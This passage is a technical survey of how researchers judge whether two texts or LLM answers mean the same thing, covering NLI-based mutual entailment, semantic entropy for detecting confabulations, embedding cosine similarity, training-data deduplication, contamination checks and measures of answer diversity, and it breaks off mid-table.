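Kuhn and colleagues take their entailment verdicts from an NLI model based on DeBERTa, a language model that first learns from ordinary text by filling in missing words. Researchers then train it further on MNLI, a collection of more than 400,000 labelled sentence pairs that crowd workers helped to write. Each worker read a sentence and wrote one that had to be true given the first, one that might be true and one that had to be false. For "The museum reopened in May after repairs", these could be "The museum had been closed", "The repairs cost more than planned" and "The museum stayed shut all year". The resulting pairs carry the labels entailment, neutral and contradiction, in that order. Training adjusts the model until it gives the right label a high probability, and it can then label new pairs.

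To compare two answers, the program takes four steps:

1. It puts the question in front of each answer.
2. It joins the two resulting texts, with a separator between them, and runs the model to get a label.
3. It swaps the two texts and runs the model again.
4. It treats the answers as equivalent only if both labels are entailment.

The model receives the question with each answer, so it compares "What is the capital of France? Paris" with "What is the capital of France? The capital of France is Paris".

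Adding the question can make entailment judgments worse, because MNLI consists of ordinary sentences, not questions with answers. Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, put each answer into a template with the headings "Question" and "Answer". The template lowered the entailment probabilities even for nearly identical answers, so they switched it off. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, also leave the question out. They found that an NLI model without the question matched a human annotator's groups about as well as a large language model that had the question in its prompt. Leaving the question out should be safe for answers in full sentences, but it is riskier for fragments such as "Paris".

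### The standard behind the test

Mutual entailment amounts to sameness of truth conditions, so it cannot distinguish between two mathematical truths, and it does not capture tone, emphasis or anything a sentence merely suggests.

When sorting answers, the test is more often too strict. Among the six Apollo answers, "20 July 1969" entails "July 1969", but not the other way round. The answer that mentions the Sea of Tranquility entails "20 July 1969", but the date alone does not entail where the module landed. No two of the six entail each other, so the test, strictly applied, puts each answer in its own class, just as comparing characters did.

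Adding the question supplies the words that a short answer leaves out, but it does not solve this problem because the details that nobody asked for are still there. Judging sameness relative to the question instead means ignoring those details.

Real NLI models are less strict than the definition because their training labels reflect what people take to follow from a sentence in ordinary reading, not what can be proved from it. Kuhn and colleagues describe their own test as slightly "soft", since it sometimes accepts pairs that are not quite equivalent. This can help, for instance if the model overlooks the Sea of Tranquility. It also means that researchers cannot tell from the definition which answers a given model will merge, so they have to measure it.

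### Semantic entropy, step by step

Kuhn and colleagues built the test in order to measure how uncertain a model is about an answer. Entropy measures how widely probability is spread: it is zero if one outcome has all of it and highest if every outcome is equally likely. Semantic entropy applies this to meaning classes in four steps:

1. **Sample.** The model answers the same question several times, typically ten, with some randomness.
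2. **Group.** The first answer starts a class. The program compares each later answer with the first member of every existing class, adds it to a class if the two entail each other, and otherwise starts a new one.
3. **Sum.** The probability of a class is the total probability of the strings in it.
4. **Take the entropy.** For a prompt *x* and meaning classes *c*, this is

$$SE(x) = -\sum_{c} p(c \mid x)\,\log p(c \mid x)$$

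Kuhn and colleagues illustrate it with three answers to the question about France's capital: "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. If every string counts separately, the entropy (with natural logarithms) is

$$-(0.5\ln 0.5 + 0.4\ln 0.4 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 0.94$$

Merging "Paris" and "It's Paris" gives a class with probability 0.9, and the entropy falls to

$$-(0.9\ln 0.9 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 0.33$$

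If the second answer had been "Rome", there would have been nothing to merge and the entropy would have stayed at 0.94. The strings have the same probabilities in both cases, so the difference in entropy comes entirely from deciding which answers mean the same thing.

The formula runs over every class that the model could produce, but a program has only the classes in its sample, so it must estimate or ignore the rest. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) rescale the probabilities of the observed classes to add up to one. They also use the average log-probability per token, because otherwise long answers would get tiny probabilities just for their length. For models whose probabilities are unavailable, they offer a "discrete" version, in which the probability of a class is its share of the sampled answers, so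 a class with seven of ten answers gets 0.7. The discrete version performed about as well as the full one.

### The first results

Kuhn and colleagues tried the method on four openly available OPT models, the largest with 30 billion parameters. They used trivia questions from TriviaQA, asked without a supporting passage, and questions from CoQA, which come with a passage. To check the grouping, they labelled 300 generations from each dataset by hand. The entailment test matched their labels 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA (95.3% in the paper's appendix). They do not report how many of the errors were false merges and how many were false splits.

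Those figures hold for fairly well-formed answers. When Kuhn and colleagues raised the sampling temperature, which controls randomness, to 1.5, many answers became nonsensical strings of words from the passage. Accuracy on 100 hand-labelled verdicts dropped to 61%. The best results came at a temperature of 0.5.

The main test was whether high semantic entropy predicts wrong answers. Researchers usually measure this with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. On TriviaQA, semantic entropy for the largest model had an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.80 for length-adjusted entropy over strings. The ten samples fell into 3.89 classes on average when the model's answer was wrong and 1.89 when it was right. Using the number of classes alone as the uncertainty score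 gave an AUROC of 0.79.

Farquhar and colleagues ran a larger test, published in *Nature*. They looked for "confabulations", their term for wrong answers that are also arbitrary, changing with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib may sometimes name the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one.

The researchers tested six models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families on five datasets covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, Google searches and simple maths problems, giving 30 combinations of task and model. For each question, the model wrote ten one-sentence answers to measure the entropy and one low-temperature answer as its best attempt. The researchers withheld the passages that come with some of the questions because the models made too few mistakes to study when they had them.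 GPT-4 then decided whether the best attempt meant the same as the reference answer, so the experiment also depended on a second judgement of sameness.

Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, against 0.691 for plain entropy, 0.698 for asking the model whether its own answer was true, and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's internal states. Its advantage over plain entropy was about 0.10, compared with 0.03 in the earlier TriviaQA result. Answer length may explain part of the larger advantage, because a full sentence allows more variation in wording than a short phrase, and plain entropy counts all of that variation as uncertainty.

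For these sentence-length answers, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the NLI model with GPT-3.5 but kept the same definition of sameness. They gave GPT-3.5 the question and two possible answers, and asked whether the first answer entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. They chose GPT-3.5 because its judgments agreed well with those of human raters and worked well for detecting confabulations.

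### What later studies found about the grouping

McCabe and colleagues compared several grouping methods with the work of a human annotator. They had GPT-4-turbo generate questions with more than one correct answer, giving it "Name a continent on Earth" as an example. After a human annotator had removed unsuitable questions and duplicates, 131 remained, and the researchers collected 100 responses to each from GPT-4o-mini. The annotator sorted the responses by meaning. The researchers then checked, for every pair of responses to a question, whether a method and the annotator agreed that the two belonged together:

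| Who judged entailment | Agreement where responses had several meanings | Agreement where all responses meant the same |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, with the question | 84% | 80% |
| NLI model, without the question | 85% | 89% |

The last column also shows the direction of the errors. If the annotator put every response to a question in one class, each disagreement must be a false split, so the language model wrongly separated about 20% of those pairs and the NLI model about 11%.

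Other evidence points to false splits. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) cites an audit in which a language model grouped answers to short factual questions with about 94% accuracy. Most of the errors were splits between wordy refusals. Two refusals can give different reasons, so neither entails the other even though both give no answer.

Short answers can produce the opposite error, in which answers with different meanings are merged. *Anchor and Check* (2026) compares two ways of grouping brief answers to trivia and search questions: exact matching after tidying up the text, and mutual entailment judged by a small NLI model. In an audit of 200 pairs that the NLI model had merged, 8% were clearly wrong. Switching from exact matching to entailment lowered the AUROC of every method based on agreement between answers, by 0.011 to 0.026. A name or a year has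 few alternative wordings, so entailment adds few correct merges and introduces some wrong ones. The paper limits this finding to the one NLI model it used.

Answer length also mattered in *HEDGE* (Gautam, Riegler and Halvorsen, 2025), which compared NLI models with embeddings for grouping answers to questions about medical images. Embeddings often worked better on the answers as given, but NLI models kept an advantage on longer responses in full sentences.

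### What later studies found about the predictions

Semantic entropy still beats plain entropy on ordinary factual questions, though by less than in the *Nature* paper. *Semantic Token Clustering for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models* (2026) reports results for six open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on questions from Google searches. Semantic entropy scored between 0.743 and 0.811 and plain entropy between 0.716 and 0.767, with a gap of 0.03 to 0.05 for each model. *BEACON* (2026) combines many signals to detect false statements. Semantic entropy was the most useful of these signals but scored only 0.595 by itself.

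Semantic entropy can also score well while measuring little more than how hard a problem looks. Pishehvar and colleagues studied when a small model should pass a question to a larger one. On made-up arithmetic problems, semantic entropy, computed from ten samples and entailment checks, predicted the small model's mistakes with an AUROC of 0.830 in one run and 0.867 in another. Ranking the problems by how many digits and operations they contained, without running any model, gave 0.839 and 0.830.

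In the same comparison on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, semantic entropy scored 0.871, while ranking problems by the number of calculation steps in the reference solution scored 0.649. Here the entropy carried information about particular questions that their difficulty did not. This is good evidence for measuring disagreement between samples, but weaker evidence for the entailment test, because the program extracted a short final answer before grouping.

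### Dates, details, hedges and negation

Farquhar and colleagues give an example where their method fails. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The full date entails the year, but the year does not entail the full date, so the method put the answers in separate classes and flagged a confabulation. They list three of the sampled answers, one with the year and two with the full date. If these were the whole sample, the discrete entropy would be 0.64, instead of the 0 it would be with all three in one class.

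GPT-3.5 had the question in its prompt and applied the test correctly. But "When was BSkyB's digital service launched?" does not indicate how precise the answer should be. Farquhar and colleagues think the difference in precision was probably irrelevant here, though it would matter in some other contexts. A better NLI model would not fix this, because the missing information is the purpose of the question.

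Extra detail causes the same problem on a larger scale. When Pishehvar and colleagues asked a model for the capital of Australia, several samples correctly named Canberra but added invented history, false statistics or the wrong region. Hardly any two of these answers entailed each other, so the entropy rose to its maximum even though nearly all the samples agreed on the capital. They solved this by extracting a short final answer from each response and grouping only those.

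That solution is right for someone who only wants to know the capital. For someone reading the whole response, the high entropy was a useful warning, because the added details were false and changed from sample to sample. After extraction, the program would report that the model is certain, even though the false details would still be in the text.

Hedges raise a similar choice, since a hedged answer does not strictly entail an unhedged one. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) prompts a model to group answers that entail each other but to ignore hedging, and the prompt's example groups "I guess Paris is the capital of France" with the unhedged statement. This discards a sign of uncertainty, because a model that wrote "I guess Paris" ten times out of ten would have a semantic entropy of zero.

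Testing entailment in both directions should separate a statement from its negation. "It landed on 20 July 1969" and "It did not land on 20 July 1969" contradict each other, so neither entails the other. Opposites can still end up in the same group when a program merges answers in chains, putting A with C because both match B. Gautam and colleagues chain their verdicts but add a filter that uses the contradiction label to keep opposites apart.

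In other cases, people disagree about the label. For part of MNLI, several people labelled each pair and the majority's choice became the correct label, so a model that gives the minority's answer counts as wrong. Checks of the grouping have the same weakness. McCabe and colleagues rely on one annotator, and another might have separated answers that this one put together. A figure such as 92.7% therefore reflects both clear mistakes and verdicts that another careful reader might have accepted.

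### Long answers

Mutual entailment becomes almost useless for whole paragraphs. Suppose that two answers make ten claims each, and that each claim has a 95% chance of finding support in the other answer. If these chances are independent, the probability that all 20 claims find support is

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

Two answers that agree on nearly everything would usually end up in different classes, so researchers split long answers into single claims.

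Farquhar and colleagues tested such a method on biographies that GPT-4 wrote of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. Generating each sentence again and comparing the versions does not work well, because one version may be about the person's family and the next about their profession. Instead, they work backwards from each claim to questions that it could answer:

1. A language model splits the biography into factual claims. The 21 biographies contained 150, of which 45 were false.
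2. For each claim, a language model writes six questions to which the claim could be an answer.
3. GPT-4 answers each question three times, as briefly as possible.
4. The program groups these three answers together with the original claim and computes the discrete semantic entropy.
5. The average over the six questions is the uncertainty score for the claim.

This method detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 directly whether each claim was likely to be true. Most of its errors came from the second step, because some questions were not about the claim's main point.

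For the fourth step, Farquhar and colleagues went back to DeBERTa and loosened the rule so that two answers count as the same if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. "1998" now matches "1 October 1998", and a short answer matches the longer claim it came from. The looser rule reduces false splits, but it is not transitive, because "1998" matches both "1 October 1998" and "5 May 1998", which contradict each other.

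The biography method checks one long answer. Comparing two long answers with each other requires something different, which Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens*, provide. They want to know whether a model gives different advice to, for example, men and women with the same qualifications. Their program splits both answers into claims and checks each claim against the whole of the other answer. It then counts the claims that the other answer entails (*C*ᴇ), leaves open (*C*ɴ) or contradicts (*C*ᴄ), in both directions together, and computes

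$$S = \frac{\alpha C_E + \beta C_N + \gamma C_C}{C_E + C_N + C_C}$$

The weights α, β and γ lie between 0 and 1. Xu and colleagues start with β and γ at zero, so that only entailed claims add to the score. With α at 1, a pair of answers containing four and six claims scores 0.7 if seven of the ten claims are entailed.

The result is a degree of similarity, so it does not sort answers into classes. That suits Xu and colleagues' purpose of testing whether answers for different groups are less similar to each other than answers for the same group. But with β and γ both at zero, a contradicted claim lowers the score no more than a missing one. If the number of supported claims is the same, two answers that recommend opposite treatments for a symptom would score the same as two answers where only one mentions the symptom. Xu and colleagues say they want to flag answers that are alike except for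 one sharply different claim, and a score with these weights could easily miss them.

### Errors that repeat

Semantic entropy measures disagreement between samples. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, the samples all fall into one class and the entropy is zero, even if every verdict about sameness is correct. Farquhar and colleagues concede that their method does not address models that are confidently wrong because of how they were trained, including models that systematically mislead their users. Kuhn and colleagues likewise warn that theirs does not protect against deception.

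*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this matters. They drew 15 samples for each question that a model had answered wrongly, and called the error self-consistent if all the samples and the original answer entailed one another. Across four models and two datasets, semantic entropy detected the other errors with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, but the self-consistent ones with an AUROC of only 0.36 to 0.54. Some of the latter scores are worse than guessing, which is expected because the definition selects errors with almost no entropy, while some correct answers vary a little.

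Tan and colleagues also compared Qwen and Llama models ranging from 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. If this trend continues, semantic entropy will be able to detect a shrinking share of errors.

The weakness is most visible on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.58 and explains that models repeat the misconceptions confidently. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) found an AUROC of about 0.51 with a large NLI model, no better than with one less than half its size. This suggests that better entailment verdicts would not help much.

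Liu connects the problem to the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. On TruthfulQA, all ten samples from the trained version of Qwen3-14B fell into one class for 28.5% of questions, compared with 1.0% for the raw version. The figure was much lower for other model families, at 5.5% for a Llama model and 1.0% for a Mistral model. It also depends on how the answers are grouped. In Liu's main experiment, grouping answers by shared words produced a single class for 40% of questions, while grouping them by embeddings did so for 79%. Some of the apparent uniformity could therefore come from false merges.

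One response is to look for uncertainty inside the model instead of in its answers. In an example from Liang and colleagues, a small model's samples agree on a wrong answer to a maths question, but its internal state still shows signs of uncertainty. According to Liu, the measure proposed in *Semantic Energy* (2025) uses the raw scores behind the token probabilities, so its value can still differ between questions when all the samples share one class.

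Another response is to compare models. Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error on a question, a larger Llama model consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. *VISTA* (Liao, Deng and Ren, 2026) uses such differences to look for hidden biases in models that answer questions about images. It pools the answers of six models and groups those that entail each other, as judged by a small language model. It then flags a model if its answers are unusually uniform but differ from those of the other models. For instance, one model responded to pictures of McDonald's with remarks about labour exploitation and harm to health, while the others gave mixed descriptions.

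Here low entropy is part of the warning, though it is usually a reassuring sign. The method flagged 142 cases, or 1.2% of the total, and human reviewers confirmed 137 of them. Nobody knows how many it missed, and it cannot flag a bias or an error that all six models share.

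## Closeness of embeddings, and removing duplicates

The entailment test needs two runs of a model for every pair of texts. Ten answers make 45 pairs, so they need at most 90 runs, but a million documents would need about a trillion. An embedding model runs only once per text, turning it into a list of numbers, and comparing any two lists takes only a little arithmetic. People who search whole training sets for texts with the same meaning therefore usually start with embeddings.

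### From two texts to a yes or no

Many embedding models are language models with an extra step. The language model computes a list of numbers for each token, and the extra step combines these, often by averaging, into one list for the whole text. To make these lists useful for comparing texts, developers train the model further on pairs of texts that belong together. Some pairs are labelled paraphrases, but many more come from the web and need no labelling, such as a question and its answer, or an article's title and body.

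The model embeds a batch of pairs at a time. Training pulls each text towards its own partner and pushes it away from the partners of the others. If *u*ᵢ is the embedding of a text and *v*ᵢ that of its partner, a common choice is to minimise

$$L_i = -\log \frac{\exp(\cos(u_i, v_i)/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(\cos(u_i, v_j)/\tau)}$$

where the sum runs over all the partners in the batch and τ is a small constant. The loss is near zero when a text is much closer to its own partner than to any other.

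The measure of closeness here is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results. The bottom is the product of their lengths as vectors, so only direction affects the cosine. For the tiny embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3), the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers.

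Someone has to pick a threshold, and the program treats two texts as the same if their cosine reaches it. Training doesn't determine where the threshold should be, because the loss depends on how much closer a text is to its partner than to the rest of the batch, not on whether the pair's cosine passes a value like 0.8 or 0.9.

The verdicts are not transitive either. If two texts each have a cosine of 0.9 with a third, each is about 26 degrees from it, so the two may be as much as 52 degrees apart, a cosine of 0.62.

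### Related texts and texts that mean the same

Embedding similarity relies on an assumption that linguists put forward in the 1950s, that expressions which occur in similar contexts have similar meanings. This works well for telling topics apart, but people also write about opposites, such as hot and cold water, in much the same sentences. The training pairs weaken the connection with meaning further, because they include questions matched with their answers, which don't say the same thing. A high cosine is therefore evidence that two texts are related, but related texts don't always have the same meaning.

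Answers (a) and (f) about Apollo 11 contradict each other, but they share nearly every word once (a) is written out as "It landed on 20 July 1969". In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) measured a cosine similarity of 0.94 for a similar pair, "Claude Shannon is the father of information theory" and the same sentence with "not". Replacing "information theory" with "quantum theory", which makes a different and false claim, still gave 0.805.

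A stricter threshold would separate these pairs, but it would also separate real paraphrases, which often share fewer words than a sentence shares with its negation. In the dataset *COSTRA 1.0* (2019), which was tested with an older embedding model, sentences rewritten to mean the opposite had an average cosine of 0.902 with the originals, and paraphrases only 0.827. Any threshold low enough to accept the average paraphrase would also accept the average opposite. Across the kinds of rewriting, the average cosine had a correlation of 0.934 with the share of unchanged characters.

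### Texts built from the same facts

Newer models do better, but how much better depends on what has changed between the texts. Wei, Morrell and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic-KG*, tested this with knowledge graphs, databases that store facts as links between things, such as a drug, the relation "increases effect" and a symptom. They built their pairs in four steps:

1. A program takes a small piece of a graph.
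2. It alters a copy by removing or replacing either things or relations.
3. GPT-4o writes two texts from the original piece and one from the altered copy.
4. GPT-4o reconstructs a graph from each text, and the text stays in the dataset only if the result matches its source exactly.

Two texts count as the same if they come from the same piece, and as different if one comes from the original and the other from the altered copy. This explicitly defines sameness as stating the same set of facts. The graphs cover general knowledge, drugs, finance and relations between species.

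The score is F1, which combines the share of "same" verdicts that were right with the share of same-meaning pairs that the method found. Half the pairs mean the same, so a program that always answered "same" would score 0.667. These are averages over the four domains:

| What changed | Embedding model (text-embedding-3-large) | NLI model | LLM judge (Gemini 1.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relations removed | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
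| Relations replaced | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Things removed | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Things replaced | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.94 |

The embedding model was poor at detecting when a text said something different about the same things, though it was good at detecting a change of subject. On the drug texts with replaced relations, such as "decreases" in place of "increases", it scored 0.655, slightly worse than always answering "same", while Gemini scored 0.974.

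The embedding model's lead on removed things is less impressive than it looks. In three of the domains, the removals cut the average graph from 13 or 14 things to about six, so the altered text lost roughly half its content. Even BLEU, which counts shared runs of words, scored 0.954 on these pairs in general knowledge. The LLM judges were also prompted to say whether two texts were semantically similar, and a text that leaves something out arguably is similar to the full version.

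Wei and colleagues tuned the embedding thresholds on a separate part of the data, an advantage the judges did not have. Tuning can also fail. On texts about species with relations removed, an older embedding model called Sentence-T5-Base scored 0.095, which is possible only if it rejected nearly all the pairs that meant the same thing. Its threshold was probably far too high for those texts. It scored 0.790 on texts about species with things removed instead of relations.

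All the models in this comparison date from 2024 or earlier, so we can learn little about current judges from the exact scores. The difficulty with relations is likely to last longer, because an embedding has to represent a whole text of 100 or 200 words as a single list of numbers, and one changed verb is a small part of that text.

### Ideas as experts see them

An embedding also doesn't take into account the purpose of the comparison. In *IDEAlign* (Nam, Langlois and colleagues, 2026), experienced teachers picked the odd one out of three comments on the same essay or maths lesson. For essays, they had to judge the comments by the changes they called for. Sixteen embedding models, along with other automatic measures, mostly failed to reproduce the teachers' choices and were sensitive to style and length.

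An LLM judge, which can read the criterion in its prompt, agreed with the experts 11 to 18% better than the other methods. It still fell short, so Nam and colleagues recommend using it to sort cases before human review rather than to replace the reviewers.

### Opposites, unrelated texts and the choice of distance

The broadest comparison is by Nikiema, Djiré and colleagues (2025), in *How Small Transformation Expose the Weakness of Semantic Similarity Measures*. They tested 18 measures on 5,068 pairs of texts and of computer programs. The texts were short descriptions of programming tasks, which a tool altered in controlled ways. These are the average similarity scores for two embedding models and an LLM judge:

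| Second text | all-mpnet-base-v2 | text-embedding-3-large | GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms substituted | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Translated into French | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Negated | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Antonyms substituted | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.25 |
| Unrelated | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.27 |

In Nikiema and colleagues' results, both embedding models confuse opposition with sameness. They score unrelated texts near zero and opposites near 0.8, so they separate those two groups very well. Nikiema and colleagues conclude instead that embeddings confuse opposition with unrelatedness, but it is GPT-4o that scores opposites and unrelated texts alike. GPT-4o is right to do so if the only question is whether two texts mean the same.

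The paper's most surprising claim is that much of the trouble comes from the cosine. Switching to Euclidean distance, the ordinary straight-line distance between two points, supposedly improved results by 24 to 66% on the same embeddings. For embeddings of length one, a better ranking is impossible:

$$\lVert u - v \rVert^2 = \lVert u \rVert^2 + \lVert v \rVert^2 - 2\,u \cdot v = 2 - 2\cos(u, v)$$

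The distance goes up exactly when the cosine goes down, so both measures rank pairs in the same order, and every cosine threshold has a distance threshold that gives the same verdicts. For example, a cosine of 0.8 corresponds to a distance of about 0.63.

The claimed gain comes from an embedding model for program code, CodeBERT. After converting the distances into similarity scores, Nikiema and colleagues got these averages:

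| Pair of programs | Cosine | Euclidean score | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same behaviour, with names or layout changed | 0.998 | 0.688 | 31% |
| Same task in two programming languages | 0.992 | 0.595 | 40% |
| Nearly identical text, different behaviour | 0.999 | 0.758 | 24% |
| Different tasks | 0.966 | 0.331 | 66% |

The "improvement" of 24 to 66% is the drop in the last two rows, where lower scores are better. But scores for programs that do the same thing also fell, by 31% and 40%. The new scale lowered the scores in all four rows without changing their order. Programs with altered behaviour still score highest, above programs that behave identically.

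CodeBERT's embeddings may have had different lengths, in which case Euclidean distance could have ordered the scores differently from cosine similarity, but on average it did not. The wider spread of the Euclidean scores may make them easier to read, and it would change the verdicts of anyone who used the same cut-off on both scales, but moving the cosine cut-off would have much the same effect. For the text embeddings, the paper reports gains of no more than 3%, and the Euclidean scores for opposites were the same or slightly higher.

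The related false positive rate of 99.9% for CodeBERT seems to be its average cosine of 0.999 restated as a rate. The underlying finding is still serious, because CodeBERT's embeddings barely change when a plus becomes a minus. GPT-4o was also unreliable on those programs, with an average score of 0.62.

### Removing near-duplicates from training data

For cleaning a training set, these weaknesses matter less than speed. Even with embeddings, comparing all pairs is impractical at this scale, since a billion texts make about 500 quadrillion pairs. Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues (2023) introduced a shortcut in *SemDeDup*, which later work has built on:

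1. An existing model embeds every item.
2. A clustering program divides the embeddings into many groups of nearby items.
3. Within each group, the program computes the cosine of every pair.
4. Items whose cosine passes a threshold count as duplicates, and the program keeps just one of them, the one furthest from the centre of the group.

Comparing a billion texts only within 50,000 equal groups would take about ten trillion comparisons, 50,000 times fewer than comparing every pair. But if two duplicates fall into different groups, the method never compares them, so it keeps both.

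Abbas and colleagues removed half of a large collection of captioned images this way, and a model trained on the rest performed nearly as well. This is good evidence that the removed half was redundant for training, but it doesn't show that each removed item meant the same as the one that was kept, and the method doesn't require that. A lower threshold removes more items, and the developer stops lowering it when the trained model starts to perform worse.

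Removing duplicates can delete rare material without noticeably changing an average benchmark score. For example, a page that corrects a popular error uses nearly the same words as the pages that repeat it, so the program may treat them as duplicates and delete the correction. To find such losses, someone would have to check a sample of the removed pairs.

Later the same year, *D4* added a second round. It first removes near-duplicates as *SemDeDup* does, because dense clumps of copies distort the grouping, then groups the remaining texts again and drops the most typical ones. The second round isn't meant to remove duplicates, and it shows how easily a method for finding sameness can become one for finding unhelpful texts. Dropping unhelpful texts is reasonable when choosing training data but would be wrong when counting answers. If what counts as a duplicate depends on the model being trained,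 as *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* argues, no single threshold can suit every model.

### Reworded test questions, and a second stage

Looking for test questions in training data requires more precision. A filter that looks for shared runs of words finds exact copies but misses reworded or translated questions. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, trained a 13-billion-parameter model on reworded benchmark questions, and it scored about as high as GPT-4 on those benchmarks.

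Embeddings can find such rewordings, but they also find questions that are only related. "When did Apollo 11 land on the Moon?" and "When did Apollo 12 land on the Moon?" differ by one digit and have different answers. A similarity threshold low enough to catch the looser rewordings would therefore also flag harmless text.

Yang and colleagues therefore used embeddings only to find the training items closest to each test question. An LLM judge then decided whether each item was a rewording of the question. They found that two large training sets overlapped with 8 to 18% of HumanEval, a programming test. This estimate is specific to their procedure, because it depends on how many candidates the embedding search returns and how the judge's prompt describes a rewording.

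Many programs now use this two-stage design, which finds candidate pairs with embeddings and then applies a stricter test to decide whether they match. Wright and colleagues applied it to 70 million claims from 27 language models about 155 topics. For each new claim, an embedding model finds the six closest earlier claims. An NLI model then checks entailment in both directions, and the claim joins the class of its best match or starts a new one.

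Testing every pair of 5,000 claims in both directions would take about 25 million runs of the NLI model, while testing only six candidates per claim takes at most 60,000. The whole study needed about 744 million runs, which Wright and colleagues estimate would have cost $44,640 with GPT-5 instead of the small NLI model.

The second stage can reject a bad pair proposed by the first, such as the two sentences about Claude Shannon, but it cannot recover a pair that the first left out. The first stage should therefore err on the side of proposing too many pairs. Wright and colleagues chose six candidates after a trial with ten, in which 98.4% of matched claims had a match among the first six. The trial could not measure how many matches ranked lower than tenth.

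They also ran a version that grouped claims by embeddings alone. An LLM judge rated how well the claims in a group belonged together, from 1 to 5, and checked whether claims left on their own should have been in a group:

| Grouping method | Rating of groups | Lone claims that belonged in a group |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings alone | 3.48 | 0.4% |
| Embeddings, then entailment | 4.17 | 13.8% |

The second stage reduced false merges but increased false splits. The size of this tradeoff is uncertain because the threshold for the embedding-only version was a reasonable guess, not a tuned value. The judge's instructions were also looser than mutual entailment, since they allowed a claim to have extra detail as long as it conveyed the group's main information. Some of the 13.8% may therefore be claims that the entailment test separated as intended.

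### Counting how many different answers a model gives

Researchers who worry that AI models will narrow what people read and think need to know how varied the models' answers are. To find out, they have to define when two answers count as different, and the main studies use very different definitions.

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) defines two answers as different if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot but different character names therefore count as the same. Zhang and colleagues labelled 1,100 pairs by this rule and trained a small language model on 1,000 of them, because they found that standard similarity measures did not match human judgement. The classifier compares each new answer with a random member of each existing class of equivalent answers.

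Out of ten answers to an open-ended prompt, GPT-4o gave 2.88 different ones on average and Claude 3 Opus 2.04. The smallest model, a Llama with one billion parameters, gave 6.74. In a smaller test, eight of the paper's authors wrote answers to 100 of the prompts, and their answers as a group were more varied than those of most of the models.

The classifier agreed with human labels on 79% of the 100 test pairs according to the main text, and on 71% according to the appendix. Errors this frequent can change the number of classes a lot. If ten answers were all equivalent and the classifier wrongly separated one pair in five, independently each time, the procedure would report about two classes on average instead of one. If all ten were different and the classifier wrongly merged one pair in five, the procedure would report five or six instead of ten. The Llama's score is higher than that, so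 the actual false merges must be rarer or less evenly spread.

A model that always gives the same answer may therefore score near two. Comparisons between models are more reliable than the counts, since the same classifier judges every model. The comparison with people is a little less reliable, because the human answers were often just a name, and the classifier may treat those differently from the models' full sentences.

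Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, do not define when two answers count as different. They collected 50 answers per model to each of 100 open-ended requests and averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs. The average exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were also close, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82, and two models produced the same motto for a social media page word for word. In a two-dimensional plot of metaphors about time from 25 models, they saw two main regions, one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

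Whether 0.8 is high depends on what it is compared with. Random pairs of answers from the whole collection score between 0.1 and 0.2, but the answers in most of these pairs respond to different requests. The current version of the paper says this range is only a guide to the scale. A fairer comparison would use pairs of answers that respond to the same request but express different ideas, such as "time is a river" and "time is a thief".

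Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, made that comparison with answers that Jiang and colleagues shared with them. They identified different ideas in two ways, by clustering embeddings and by having an LLM read the answers. With clustering, pairs of different ideas had a typical cosine of 0.72, and 32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8. With the LLM, the typical cosine was 0.70, and 20% exceeded 0.8. Much of the similarity comes from answering the same request.

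Some of the effect remains. Jiang and colleagues report that 61.2% of response pairs exceeded 0.8 even with a sampling method meant to increase variety, which is two to three times the share among different ideas. This comparison may be rougher than it looks, because Jiang and colleagues call these figures shares of pairs, but elsewhere their setup first averages the pairs for each request, which would give a share of averages instead. Neither team had a usable set of human answers, so they can't rule out that people compare time to a river, a very old metaphor, just as often.

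Schaeffer and colleagues also counted groups among 2,150 time metaphors from 43 of the original models. The result depended almost entirely on the method:

| Method | Groups found |
|---|---|
| Spectral clustering of embeddings | 4 |
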